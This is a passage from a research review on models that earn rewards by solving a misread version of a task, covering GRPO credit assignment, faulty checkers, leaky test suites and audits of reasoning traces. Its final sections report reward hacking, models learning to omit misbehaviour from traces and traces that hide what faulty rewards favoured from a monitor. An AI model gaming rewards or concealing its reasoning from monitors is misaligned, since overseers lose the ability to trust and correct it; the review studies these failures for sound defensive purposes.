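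These are flawed positives, and only some of them are misreadings. A judge that overlooks a historical error has still understood the task. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer misreading, in which a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 checked the lengths, found that the first response exceeded the limit and noticed that it never named the product. The smaller o3-mini chose the same response as o3, but partly because that response had the heading "Under 100 Characters". It had checked whether the response mentioned the limit instead of whether the advertisements met it.

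That study tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and measured what share of the human annotators' reasons each model reproduced when it could list only a few. Even the best models scored only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two picked the preferred response about equally often. A low score does not prove that a model's reasons were bad, because a valid reason gets no credit if no annotator mentioned it, and two people might explain the same preference differently. The result does show that the mismatch persisted in stronger models than those in the table above.

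The mathematics result is less general than the contrast suggests. In the study of Miracle Steps, 38% of a small model's correct answers had flaws, but the problems were often harder than those in MATH-500, the models were different, and the reviewers may have been stricter.

### Estimating hidden misreadings from wrong answers

Several studies classify the mistakes behind wrong answers. They leave out correct answers, but they do show how often models misread tasks at all. That allows a rough estimate of the misreadings that passed. If F misreadings led to wrong answers and k is the coincidence rate, then

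misreadings that passed = F × k / (1 − k)

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, examined 583 wrong answers that Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, gave on the 5,000 problems of the MATH test set. They found 185 errors in understanding the problem:

| error | cases |
|---|---|
| misread a figure, table or graph | 69 |
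| ignored a condition | 53 |
| added a condition | 31 |
| misinterpreted a condition | 27 |
| misinterpreted a range, quantity or comparison | 5 |

The model visibly misread about 3.7% of the problems. If k is 0.02, the formula gives about four more misreadings that led to correct answers. If every problem had been multiple choice, with k at 0.25, it would give about 62. The estimate of four in several thousand correct answers agrees well with the very low mismatch rate on MATH-500.

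Models misread problems far more often in difficult physics. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao et al., 2026) collected 11,586 olympiad-level problems, of which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 28.1%. The paper sorted 100 of the model's wrong answers by cause. Errors of "physical perception", meaning a wrong picture of the situation, accounted for 31%, misapplied laws for 25%, algebraic mistakes for 18% and misread geometry or diagrams for 8%. One problem stated that the tension in a rope was zero. The model took this to mean that the whole system was in free fall, so it missed one of the two solutions.

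If the perception errors and misread diagrams are all misreadings, Claude misread at least 28% of the problems, over seven times the rate for MATH. With k again at 0.02, about 2% of its correct answers would rest on a misreading. But about one problem in nine asks for a qualitative conclusion, such as which of two quantities is larger. For those problems, k could be far higher, and so could the share of correct answers that rest on a misreading.

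Part of the difficulty can be understanding the language of the question. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* sorted wrong answers to AIME problems that the researchers had translated into nine languages. For Latvian, misunderstanding the problem accounted for about 34% of the errors, whether the model reasoned in Latvian or in English, which it knows better.

These estimates depend heavily on k, which none of the three studies measured. They also depend on human or model judgments about why an answer was wrong, which are often debatable. In Yoshida and colleagues' scheme, for instance, a single wrong answer can count under several headings.

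### Frontier models that answer a different question

The MATH results come from a model released in 2024. Evidence from quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics, suggests that the problem has since become much rarer but has not disappeared. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models, the newest from September 2026, on 75 graduate- and research-level problems. Twelve models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem.

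Another model, Claude Opus 5, sorted the wrong answers by cause. Two of its four categories are close to misreading. "Instruction following" includes answers that give a different quantity from the one requested, such as the square of a mass instead of the mass, or a result for four dimensions instead of any number of dimensions. "Strong prior" covers answers in which a familiar textbook result replaces what the problem specified. For example, on a problem that fixed the scale of a conserved charge, Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, derived the right expression but then multiplied it by a constant to get the more conventional version.

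| cause of the wrong answer | stronger half of the models | weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| wrong physics | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| calculation error | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| strong prior | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| instruction following | 31.5% | 20.8% |

Stronger models do not misread more often. Instruction-following errors make up a larger share of their failures, but they fail on far fewer problems. According to the published scores, the stronger half of the models failed on about 5% of the problems and the weaker half on about a third. Instruction-following errors therefore occurred in under 2% of the stronger models' responses, compared with about 7% for the weaker ones. These figures overstate misreading because the category includes correct answers left outside the required box and responses that stopped too early.

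All of these answers failed. The correct answers are exact formulas, and the grading rules reject a different quantity even if it converts easily into the right one. A mass and its square are different expressions, so k is close to zero for this kind of mistake.

On average, 7.2% of correct answers were not supported by the model's own derivation. The rate was 20% to 40% for the Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a calculation implying that a certain quantity was always 2. It then gave the correct formula, which varies with a parameter, and credited "careful sign tracking". It had probably remembered the formula. This is a flawed positive but not a misreading, because the model answered the question it was asked.

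The 7.2% is also imprecise. On a sample of 60 responses, the judging model agreed with three human experts on 98% of its decisions about correctness but only 73% of those about whether the derivation supported the answer. That is too much disagreement to measure a rate of 7% closely, though the large gap between weak and strong models is harder to explain as noise.

### Comparing the rates

The table brings the main figures together. Only the grid-puzzle row and the row for confirmed wrong queries come close to counting misreadings.

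| domain | answer format | what the researchers counted | share of correct or passing results | models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid puzzles as text | a complete grid | unintended or incorrect rule | 19–27% | 2025 |
| database queries, Spider | a table of results | different result on further databases | 10% | specialized models built on 2024–25 models |
| database queries, Spider | a table of results | the same, where an AI reviewer blamed the model | 2.6% | as above |
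| database queries, Spider 2.0 | a table of results | different result on a second database | 26–35% | GPT 5.4, early 2026 |
| mathematics, MATH-500 | a number or formula | invalid solution | "extremely low" | 2025 |
| judging pairs of responses | one of two | critique unlike the human reasons | 26–44% | 2025 |
| quantum field theory | an exact formula | derivation does not support the answer | 7.2% on average, near zero for the best | 2024 to September 2026 |

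The number of possible answers explains the gap between mathematics and judging, but it doesn't explain the results on grid puzzles. Even a 3-by-3 grid in ten colors has a billion possible fillings, so a random guess would almost never be right. Yet about a quarter of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

A model arrives at a wrong rule by searching for one that reproduces all the examples, not by choosing at random. The new grid usually resembles the examples, so a rule that has worked on three examples will often work on the new grid too. Database queries that omit one condition behave similarly. In both cases the misread problem is close to the intended one, so k is far higher than one would expect from the number of possible answers.

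Aletheia's unintended proofs are an extreme case. When the checker shares the misreading, k is simply the chance of finding a valid proof.

The rate seems to depend more on how hard the task is for the model than on when the model was released, and neither the newest models nor the oldest have consistently low rates. The best models of late 2026 rarely gave unsupported answers in quantum field theory, where they solved nearly every problem. But GPT 5.4, also from 2026, had one of the highest rates of false matches, on a benchmark where it passed only 40% of the problems. A rate that a developer measures on today's benchmarks may therefore not hold for the harder tasks it trains on next.

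## What reinforcement learning does with rewarded misreadings

A rewarded misreading makes a benchmark score slightly too high. In training, it also changes the model, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more likely. Researchers have mostly studied this effect through related problems, such as faulty checkers, weak test suites and flawed reasoning in general, and not all of their results apply equally well to misreadings.

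### How GRPO divides the credit

Under GRPO, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses pass, and one of those four misread the task. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so each passing response gets

(1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1

and each failing response gets −1. The misreading gets the same advantage as the three correct readings.

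Now suppose the task is harder and only the misreading passes. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the misreading gets

(1 − 0.125) / 0.33 = +2.65

The other seven responses get −0.38 each. Some may be based on a correct reading of the task but contain an arithmetic mistake, and GRPO makes those less likely too.

| responses that pass, out of eight | advantage of a pass | advantage of a failure |
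|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success is therefore reinforced most strongly. This is useful when the success is genuine, but passes on hard tasks are also the most likely to rest on a misreading. The Dr. GRPO variant skips the division by the standard deviation. A single pass in eight attempts then gets an advantage of 0.875, and each of four passes in eight gets 0.5, so the gap is smaller but remains.

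GRPO also applies a response's advantage to every token in it. If a model finds the perimeter of a 3 by 6 rectangle by multiplying the sides, training strengthens the multiplication along with the answer of 18.

Over many tasks, reinforcement learning favors whichever reading passes more often, as Wen and colleagues' theorem implies. But on a single task where a misreading always gives the right answer, it can favor the misreading. Whether the misreading then spreads depends on the other tasks.

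### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of checker error. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct, as when a program flips one verdict in five by chance. The probability of a systematic error depends on the task and on what the response contains.

If the developer wants to reward correct readings, a rewarded misreading is a systematic error. For example, the area and perimeter of a 3 by 6 rectangle are both 18, so a model that confuses the two and calculates correctly is rewarded on every attempt.

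Rad and colleagues found that random errors tend to average out and mostly slow training, provided that correct answers still pass more often than wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so tolerance for these errors varies between models.

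When a checker makes systematic errors, a model can learn to produce whatever triggers them, which it can't do with random errors. The checker's error rate then rises during training, so a low rate at the start doesn't guarantee a good result.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could track the models' true accuracy while training them with a deliberately faulty checker. They trained two models for 500 steps, with four responses to each problem, then tested them on 500 new problems.

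| error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| none | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

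Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo still ended 13.5 points lower in the worst case. Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more damage, and the extent of the damage depended on which ones the checker accepted.

The two keywords had such different effects because each came with a different way of answering. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly solved the problem properly. Soon nearly every response passed, so the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. For the sum above, one such response gave −33.0534 instead of 79.637.

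To generalize this, the researchers measured the average advantage that responses containing a given phrase would have under a correct checker, which they call the phrase's conditional advantage. They then trained 51 more models, each with a checker that accepted a different three-word phrase. Three of the results show the pattern.

| phrase | share of responses at the start | conditional advantage | final true accuracy |
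|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" were both associated with worse answers. The rarer phrase disappeared, but the more common one came to dominate the model's output, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving anything. If misreadings behave the same way, one that a model already makes often is more dangerous than an occasional one.

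The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value passed fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse.

How reliably the error was rewarded mattered more. When a response containing "python" passed only half the time, the models no longer exploited the error, because solving the problem brought more reward. Confusing area with perimeter is also rewarded unreliably, since it gives the wrong answer for almost every rectangle. Writing "over 34" for "34 or over" is rewarded as reliably as the original "python" error if no test database contains anyone aged exactly 34.

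These comparisons are only analogies, because the models did not have to misunderstand a problem to earn the reward. The planted keywords were unrelated to the question, and the near misses came from bad arithmetic.

The study also used a correct checker for some of the training steps. Using it once every ten steps mostly fixed the milder cases, but "python" required it every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A model cannot combine a misreading with a correct reading of the same condition, so this remedy might work differently for misreadings.

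### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied natural checker errors instead of planted ones. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the exercises, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps, and Zhang chose the main comparison in advance.

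The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on 292 new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.20 points. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points that Zhang had set beforehand.

This was not because the weak tests rarely rewarded wrong programs. Zhang inspected all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged 47.6% of them wrong (interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an invalid input or a time limit.

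Some of these exclusions depend on how the exercise is read. One exercise asks for a program that removes names starting with a lowercase letter. The reference solution also requires the remaining letters to be lowercase, so a program that follows the instructions fails 38 of the 111 extra tests. Another exercise doesn't specify whether an empty expression counts as balanced. Zhang did not count a program as wrong if it failed because of a defensible reading. The programs Zhang did count as wrong may include misreadings, but they also include ordinary bugs, and the study does not separate the two.

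Groups in which only bad responses passed were common. In 11.9% of GRPO groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests. The figures for two other small models were 13.7% and 13.9%. All the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that failed the extra tests.

Even so, the share of such programs among rewarded responses stayed flat in two models and fell slightly in the third, and it did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps. Zhang also sampled the models before training and looked at 11 exercises where the same wrong output kept earning rewards. In 9 of them, that output was at least as common before training among the programs that only the weak tests accepted. The weak tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the models were already making without introducing new ones.

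The contrast with "python" probably comes from how many problems rewarded each error. Writing "python" earned a reward on every problem, while the wrong programs earned rewards mainly on particular exercises. On the 77 exercises that Zhang had identified as leaky before training, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. A bug that passed on one exercise did little to earn a reward on the next, and most exercises kept rewarding correct code. A misreading could follow either pattern, depending on whether the same confusion passes on many tasks or only a few.

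Zhang needed to sample only 16 programs per exercise before training to find the exercises whose tests let bad programs pass. The share of programs that passed only the weak tests predicted where bad programs would later earn rewards (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the tests for the worst 18 exercises would remove about half of these rewards.

The reassuring result may not extend to larger models, longer tasks or longer training. Even in the settings tested, some damage may not show in the averages. On new exercises with leaky tests, the model trained on weak tests scored 1.6 points lower than its counterpart, but in a second model family, the one trained on weak tests scored 1.4 points higher.

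### Flawed solutions early and late in training

Ding and colleagues tracked flawed positives in mathematics while a model was training. Accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of correct responses stayed at around 30%. When they treated flawed positives as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with a better score on AIME 2024. They conclude that flawed solutions help a model reach right answers while it can't yet produce sound ones, but hold it back later.

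The FAPO method is meant to keep the early benefit and remove the later harm. A sound correct response earns 1, a flawed correct response earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. Because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, a reward of 0 counts as good when that average is negative and bad when it is positive.

| group of eight responses | flawed response, ordinary GRPO | flawed response, FAPO | sound response, FAPO |
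|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 1 flawed, 6 wrong | +1.73 | +0.90 | +2.33 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.58 | −0.30 | +0.90 |

FAPO starts to discourage flawed responses once sound ones outnumber wrong ones. But when a misreading is the only response to pass a hard task, the penalty has no effect, even if the detector catches the misreading. With one reward of 0 and seven of −1, the flawed response still gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as in ordinary GRPO.

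The detector is a model with 4 billion parameters. During training, it earned a reward for correctly judging whether a solution was flawed, but lost part of that reward if it misplaced the error. If a ten-step solution went wrong at step 4 and the detector chose step 7, it lost 0.3. The penalty was meant to discourage guessing. Before training, the detector flagged too many sound solutions, partly because small models flag trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions. Training raised its F1 score from 81.2 to 89.4, slightly above the 87.8 of the much larger model that had labeled its training data.

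The table shows the effect on a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| benchmark | accuracy, ordinary training | accuracy, FAPO | flawed share of correct answers, ordinary training | flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

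A language model judged which answers were flawed. The researchers also read 20 correct answers from each model on each benchmark, and their counts of flawed answers also fell (from 4 to 2, from 1 to 0 and from 10 to 7), though the samples are too small to confirm the size of the change. The flawed share fell least on the multiple-choice questions, where it is easiest to reach the right answer by accident. FAPO training used only mathematics, which may also explain the smaller drop.

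A harsher penalty that took effect sooner against flawed responses worked better still. A smaller model scored 32.1 with no penalty, 36.8 with the standard one and 39.6 with the harsher one. The standard setting may therefore give too much weight to the early help from flawed solutions.

It is unclear how much of this applies to misreadings. Ding and colleagues analyze three flawed solutions in detail. One problem asks for the sum of a set whose members are 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The model made a counting error and concluded that the set was the numbers from 1 to 10, which have the same sum, 55. In another, the model made an algebra mistake and then guessed the answer. Only the third resembles a misreading. The model assumed that two equations share the root 1, which the question doesn't state. But this follows from the other conditions, so the model skipped a proof rather than solving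 a different problem.

### Gains from random rewards

Better scores after training do not prove that the model learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which did not depend on whether the model answered correctly or read the task correctly. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded.

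Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to habits from earlier training. The model wrote its reasoning as computer code, without running it, in 65% of its responses before training with uninformative rewards and in over 90% afterward. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often failed to improve with the same training. In the arithmetic experiment, a similar habit of writing code sharply reduced accuracy, so strengthening a habit helps only if the habit suits the model and the task.

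They trace the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so clipping doesn't restrain its increase. Over many random updates, this difference can favor what the model already tends to write.

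Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test as evidence of memorization. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculations that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable results, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

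Memorization may not fully explain the gains either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that it considers free of such overlap, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's responses are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. This suggests that the instruction alone can bring out useful behavior, which some random updates then reinforce.

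These experiments show that a developer can't infer from a higher score that training improved how a model reads questions, though none of them measured misreadings. If clipping strengthens existing habits, it could strengthen a habitual misreading that doesn't affect the reward.

### When both readings earn the same reward

A misreading can give the same answers as the intended task throughout training and differ only later. For example, only two rectangles with whole-number sides have equal area and perimeter, the 3 by 6 and the 4 by 4. If a model were trained to find perimeters using only these two, it would get the same reward for computing the area. Which calculation it learned would then depend on its earlier habits and on which was easier for it. The difference would appear only on other rectangles, such as a 5 by 8, which has a perimeter of 26 and an area of 40.

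Researchers call the general problem goal misgeneralization. A system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated this with a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

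Of these experiments, this one is structurally closest to a rewarded misreading. The reward was accurate, since the agent did reach the coin each time, but its behavior fitted a different goal equally well. The agent was a small game-playing network with no written instructions, however, so it had no question to misread. A language model has the wording of the task as well as the reward, which may help it learn the intended goal.

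The natural remedy is to include tasks on which the two readings give different answers. Suppose these make up 5% of the training set, and the model carries out either calculation correctly 90% of the time. Reading correctly earns an average reward of 0.9, and misreading earns 0.855. The difference is small but always favors the correct reading. GRPO can use this difference only if the model sometimes reads those tasks correctly.

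An accurate reward may not prevent a model from learning bad behavior if the reasoning behind its right answers is bad. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They told a model to cheat on coding tasks, discarded every response that actually cheated, and trained the model on the remaining responses with the instruction removed. The trained model cheated more often than before. The researchers think the remaining responses still contained more reasoning about cheating than usual, and the model learned to reason that way.

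That experiment used imitation of selected responses instead of GRPO, and it concerned deliberate cheating. But GRPO, too, strengthens the reasoning in a successful response along with the answer. If a model reasons about area and is rewarded for its answer on the 3 by 6 rectangle, it could become more likely to reason about area on the next rectangle, where doing so would give the wrong answer.

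## Whether written reasoning shows which problem was solved

A 3 by 6 rectangle has an area and a perimeter of 18, so if a model learned to compute areas from that example, its answers there would not reveal whether it had learned area or perimeter, but its written reasoning might. Auditing that reasoning works only if the model reached its answer in roughly the way it wrote down. Recent experiments suggest that this is true only under some conditions.

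### The steps of an audit

Suppose a cinema charges $4 a ticket and gives one free ticket to any group of five or more. A model is asked what six tickets cost and gives the correct answer, $20. It writes that one ticket in every five is free, so a group of six gets one free ticket and pays 5 × $4.

The auditor lists the task's conditions, quantities and goal, then makes a second list, under the same three headings, from the trace. The second list should contain what the model's calculation uses, which may differ from how the model restates the question at the start.

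| | task | trace |
|---|---|---|
| price | $4 a ticket | $4 a ticket |
| discount | one free ticket for a group of five or more | one free ticket in every five |
| number of tickets | six | six |
| goal | total cost | total cost |

The lists differ on the discount. The auditor then looks for where the trace first departs from the task, which here is the opening clause. The later steps follow correctly from that clause, so someone who checked only those steps would find nothing wrong.

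Finally, the auditor checks that the answer depends on the departure. Here it does, because the model used its own rule to get the free ticket in its calculation. Ten tickets would cost $36 under the real offer and $32 under the model's rule, so these are different problems. If a model states the wrong rule but corrects it before calculating, the auditor should not count the response as a misreading.

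Following a rule through the text shows only that the written argument depends on it. It is more direct to have the model continue from different points in its own solution. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did something similar with their company's judging model, which estimates the probability that each step contains the first error. On a standard test of finding the first error, the judge scored an F1 of 0.772, against 0.722 for a smaller model built to score steps. They had the solving model restart from the steps the judge had flagged, and concluded that those steps contained real errors. Restarting from random steps showed no such effect. But they restarted only failed solutions, so they did not test the method on rewarded misreadings.

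### Human and model auditors

People can audit written reasoning, but they are slow. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, the physicists and the debating models often disagreed about which step contained the first error.

A judging model is faster, but the developer has to give it the task's conditions and tell it to treat a mismatch with them as an error. If the developer asks only whether each step follows from the one before, the model could reasonably pass the cinema solution.

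In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on physics problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, sort the errors in its wrong answers into four classes. One class, "factual" errors, covers misreading the problem, misremembering physics and contradicting an earlier result. On the 20 problems where reinforcement learning had helped most, major factual errors fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong response, while the other classes stayed at similar rates.

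The model may therefore have misread fewer problems after training, but the class is too broad to show whether it did. A separate label for misreading would be more informative, but it could be hard to apply because the same written error can come from misreading the question or misremembering a definition. When the researchers tried larger sets of labels, the judge often switched between labels from one run to the next, and human experts found that the alternatives were often equally valid.

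They also audited only wrong answers. That makes the judge's task easier, because a wrong answer guarantees an error to find. With a correct answer, the judge must also decide whether there is an error.

### Long traces and abandoned attempts

The cinema solution is a single sentence, while the traces in Woodward and colleagues' study averaged about 7,100 tokens before training and contained about 24 explicit self-corrections each, such as "Wait, no" or "Let me recalculate".

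At first, the researchers gave the judge the whole trace and a reference solution. This failed on traces of more than 10,000 tokens, because the judge often attributed the error to an attempt that the model had already abandoned. In an audit for misreadings, the same fault would create false alarms by flagging models that had considered the wrong reading of a question and rejected it. Checking the trace line by line also failed, because the judge could not assess a line without the derivation around it.

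Woodward and colleagues then divided the work into three stages:

1. The judge splits the reference solution into steps.
2. It deletes repeated work, abandoned attempts and filler from the trace, then splits what remains into 5 to 15 steps.
3. It compares the two lists, matching equivalent steps even if they come in a different order, and compares the final computer code separately.

In the second stage, the judge may delete text but not rewrite it, because a judge that summarized the trace might silently correct the mistake it was supposed to find. The researchers did not formally compare different deletion instructions, though a separate check with another tool gave similar overall results.

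Because the judge removes expressions of self-doubt, it may delete the passage where a model settles on a reading of the question, such as "perhaps they mean one free ticket in every five". An audit for misreadings should probably keep any sentence about what the question means if the model then acts on that reading.

Reinforcement learning increased the average length of correct solutions from 3,594 to 5,399 tokens and the average number of self-corrections from 12.9 to 20.6. Part of the increase may come from the trained model solving harder problems. Either way, the responses became harder for an auditor to read when checking for rewarded misreadings.

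### Arithmetic traces that a program can check

The strongest test of the assumption behind audits comes from Puduppully and colleagues, whose manatee problem appeared earlier. They used school mathematics problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use, so they did not need fallible judges. They trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems that needed up to 15 operations. Every training example included a valid trace with no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty, up to 23 operations.

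The program accepts a trace only if it defines each name before using it, calculates correctly, uses the right quantities as inputs to each step, and ends with the quantity the question asks for. The table gives the results for one model. The second and third rows come from the study's published counts.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| responses with a correct answer | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
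| responses with an invalid trace | 1.2% | 19.8% | 57.6% |
| invalid traces that still led to a correct answer | 41% | 32% | 32% |
| correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

Almost all correct answers had a valid trace at the hardest difficulty included in training, but nearly a third had an invalid trace at the hardest difficulty not included in training. Doubling the length of training made little difference.

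The third row can be read as the rate at which invalid traces in general reach the correct answer by coincidence. It was about a third at both untrained levels, well above the 15% that a program would score by always answering zero. As the problems got harder, the model wrote many more invalid traces, but each was no more likely to reach the correct answer.

Of the 750 correct answers with invalid traces at 23 operations, 384 (51%) had traces that passed every check on grammar, order and arithmetic. These traces failed only when the program compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity. In one problem, each stork has 7 more thalami than each owl has organs. The model instead added 7 to the number of cells in each owl. The owl's organ and cell counts were both zero, so the answer was unaffected. An auditor reading this trace without the problem would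 have had no reason to object.

In 234 of the 377 cases where a step used the wrong quantity, the substitute had the same value or gave the same result. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero wiped out the error. In 20, the wrong value carried through to the end but the answer matched anyway. For example, one model got 15 for a quantity x that should have been 6, but the question asked for

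9 × ((x + 5) − x)

which is 45 for any x, or 22 in this study's arithmetic, which wraps around at 23. The auditor's last step matters in such cases, because the trace contains a real departure that the answer does not depend on.

These figures cover invalid traces of every kind. Of the 2,376 correct answers, 377 (16%) came with steps with the wrong quantity, which is the closest the study comes to counting misreadings. That count is probably too high, since a model can interpret a sentence correctly and still mix up which letter stands for which quantity. Most of the other invalid traces did not follow the required format well enough for the program to read them.

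### Right answers beside unrelated traces

In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on problems with correct answers but with traces from other problems. The model learned to write irrelevant traces, and none of them passed the checks. Within the trained range of difficulty, it still answered 82% of problems correctly. Asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote about canned peas and chicken wings, calculated that everything was zero, and then correctly answered 11.

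This model had often solved the right problem without using its written reasoning, though an auditor reading that reasoning would conclude that it had misread every question. A model trained to answer without a trace did slightly better, at 88%. The model trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. Beyond the trained range, it did little better than always answering zero.

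The result was different when the researchers shuffled the tokens in the first tenth of the sentences in each training trace. The trained model wrote similar gibberish followed by normal sentences, and no trace passed the checks. Yet it was as accurate as the model trained on valid traces, even at 23 operations (60% against 58%). When they shuffled the first 30% of the sentences, accuracy at 15 operations was 75%, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no trace. The text therefore helped the model even though nobody could follow it as an argument.

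A trace that contains only the necessary steps can also mislead readers into thinking that the model understood the goal. The model largely copied the style of its training traces. When those were minimal, 99.9% of its own traces at 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with only 40% when the training traces calculated every quantity in the problem.

The researchers do not think the rates apply directly to leading models, because their own models were small and the problems artificial. An invalid trace does not prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and the study did not measure whether traces reflect the computation behind an answer. It shows that a model can give a correct answer with an invalid trace even when every training trace is valid and the model has no incentive to hide anything. The models learned by imitation, so the study does not show how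 rewards affect traces.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

Earlier research found that reasoning traces can omit what drove an answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, and checking whether the model mentions it. Puduppully and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) among several studies in which plausible explanations left out factors that had influenced the answer. In an earlier study they cite, researchers cut short or corrupted models' traces and often got the same answer, though how often depended on the task. Haskins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents describing a monitor, and the models learned to leave their misbehavior out of their traces.

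Omissions in a trace are hard to interpret because many misreadings consist of ignoring a condition. In the earlier bakery example, the flour limit does not affect the answer. If a trace never mentions flour, an auditor can't tell from the text whether the model overlooked the limit or saw that it made no difference.

### Traces under a faulty reward

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens to reasoning traces when the reward favors something other than the stated task. They trained three open models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a faulty one, using the same prompts. The last column shows how often the models trained on the faulty reward did what that reward favored.

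| task | what the prompt asked for | what the faulty reward favored | how often the models did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| writing | a response within a word limit | exceeding the limit | 100% |
| judging | a fair comparison of two responses that people liked equally | preferring Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude | 93–100% |
| programming | a correct solution | passing at least one test and failing at least one | 59–67% |

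With the correct reward, the models almost never did these things on the first two tasks and did so in 11% to 15% of cases on the third.

A monitoring model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the prompt, the task's intended goal and the reasoning trace, but not the final response, and judged whether the model that wrote the trace was pursuing the intended goal. It flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the faulty reward. On the writing task, models wrote in their traces about how to stay within the length limit, then produced responses up to three times as long. On the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. Some programming traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

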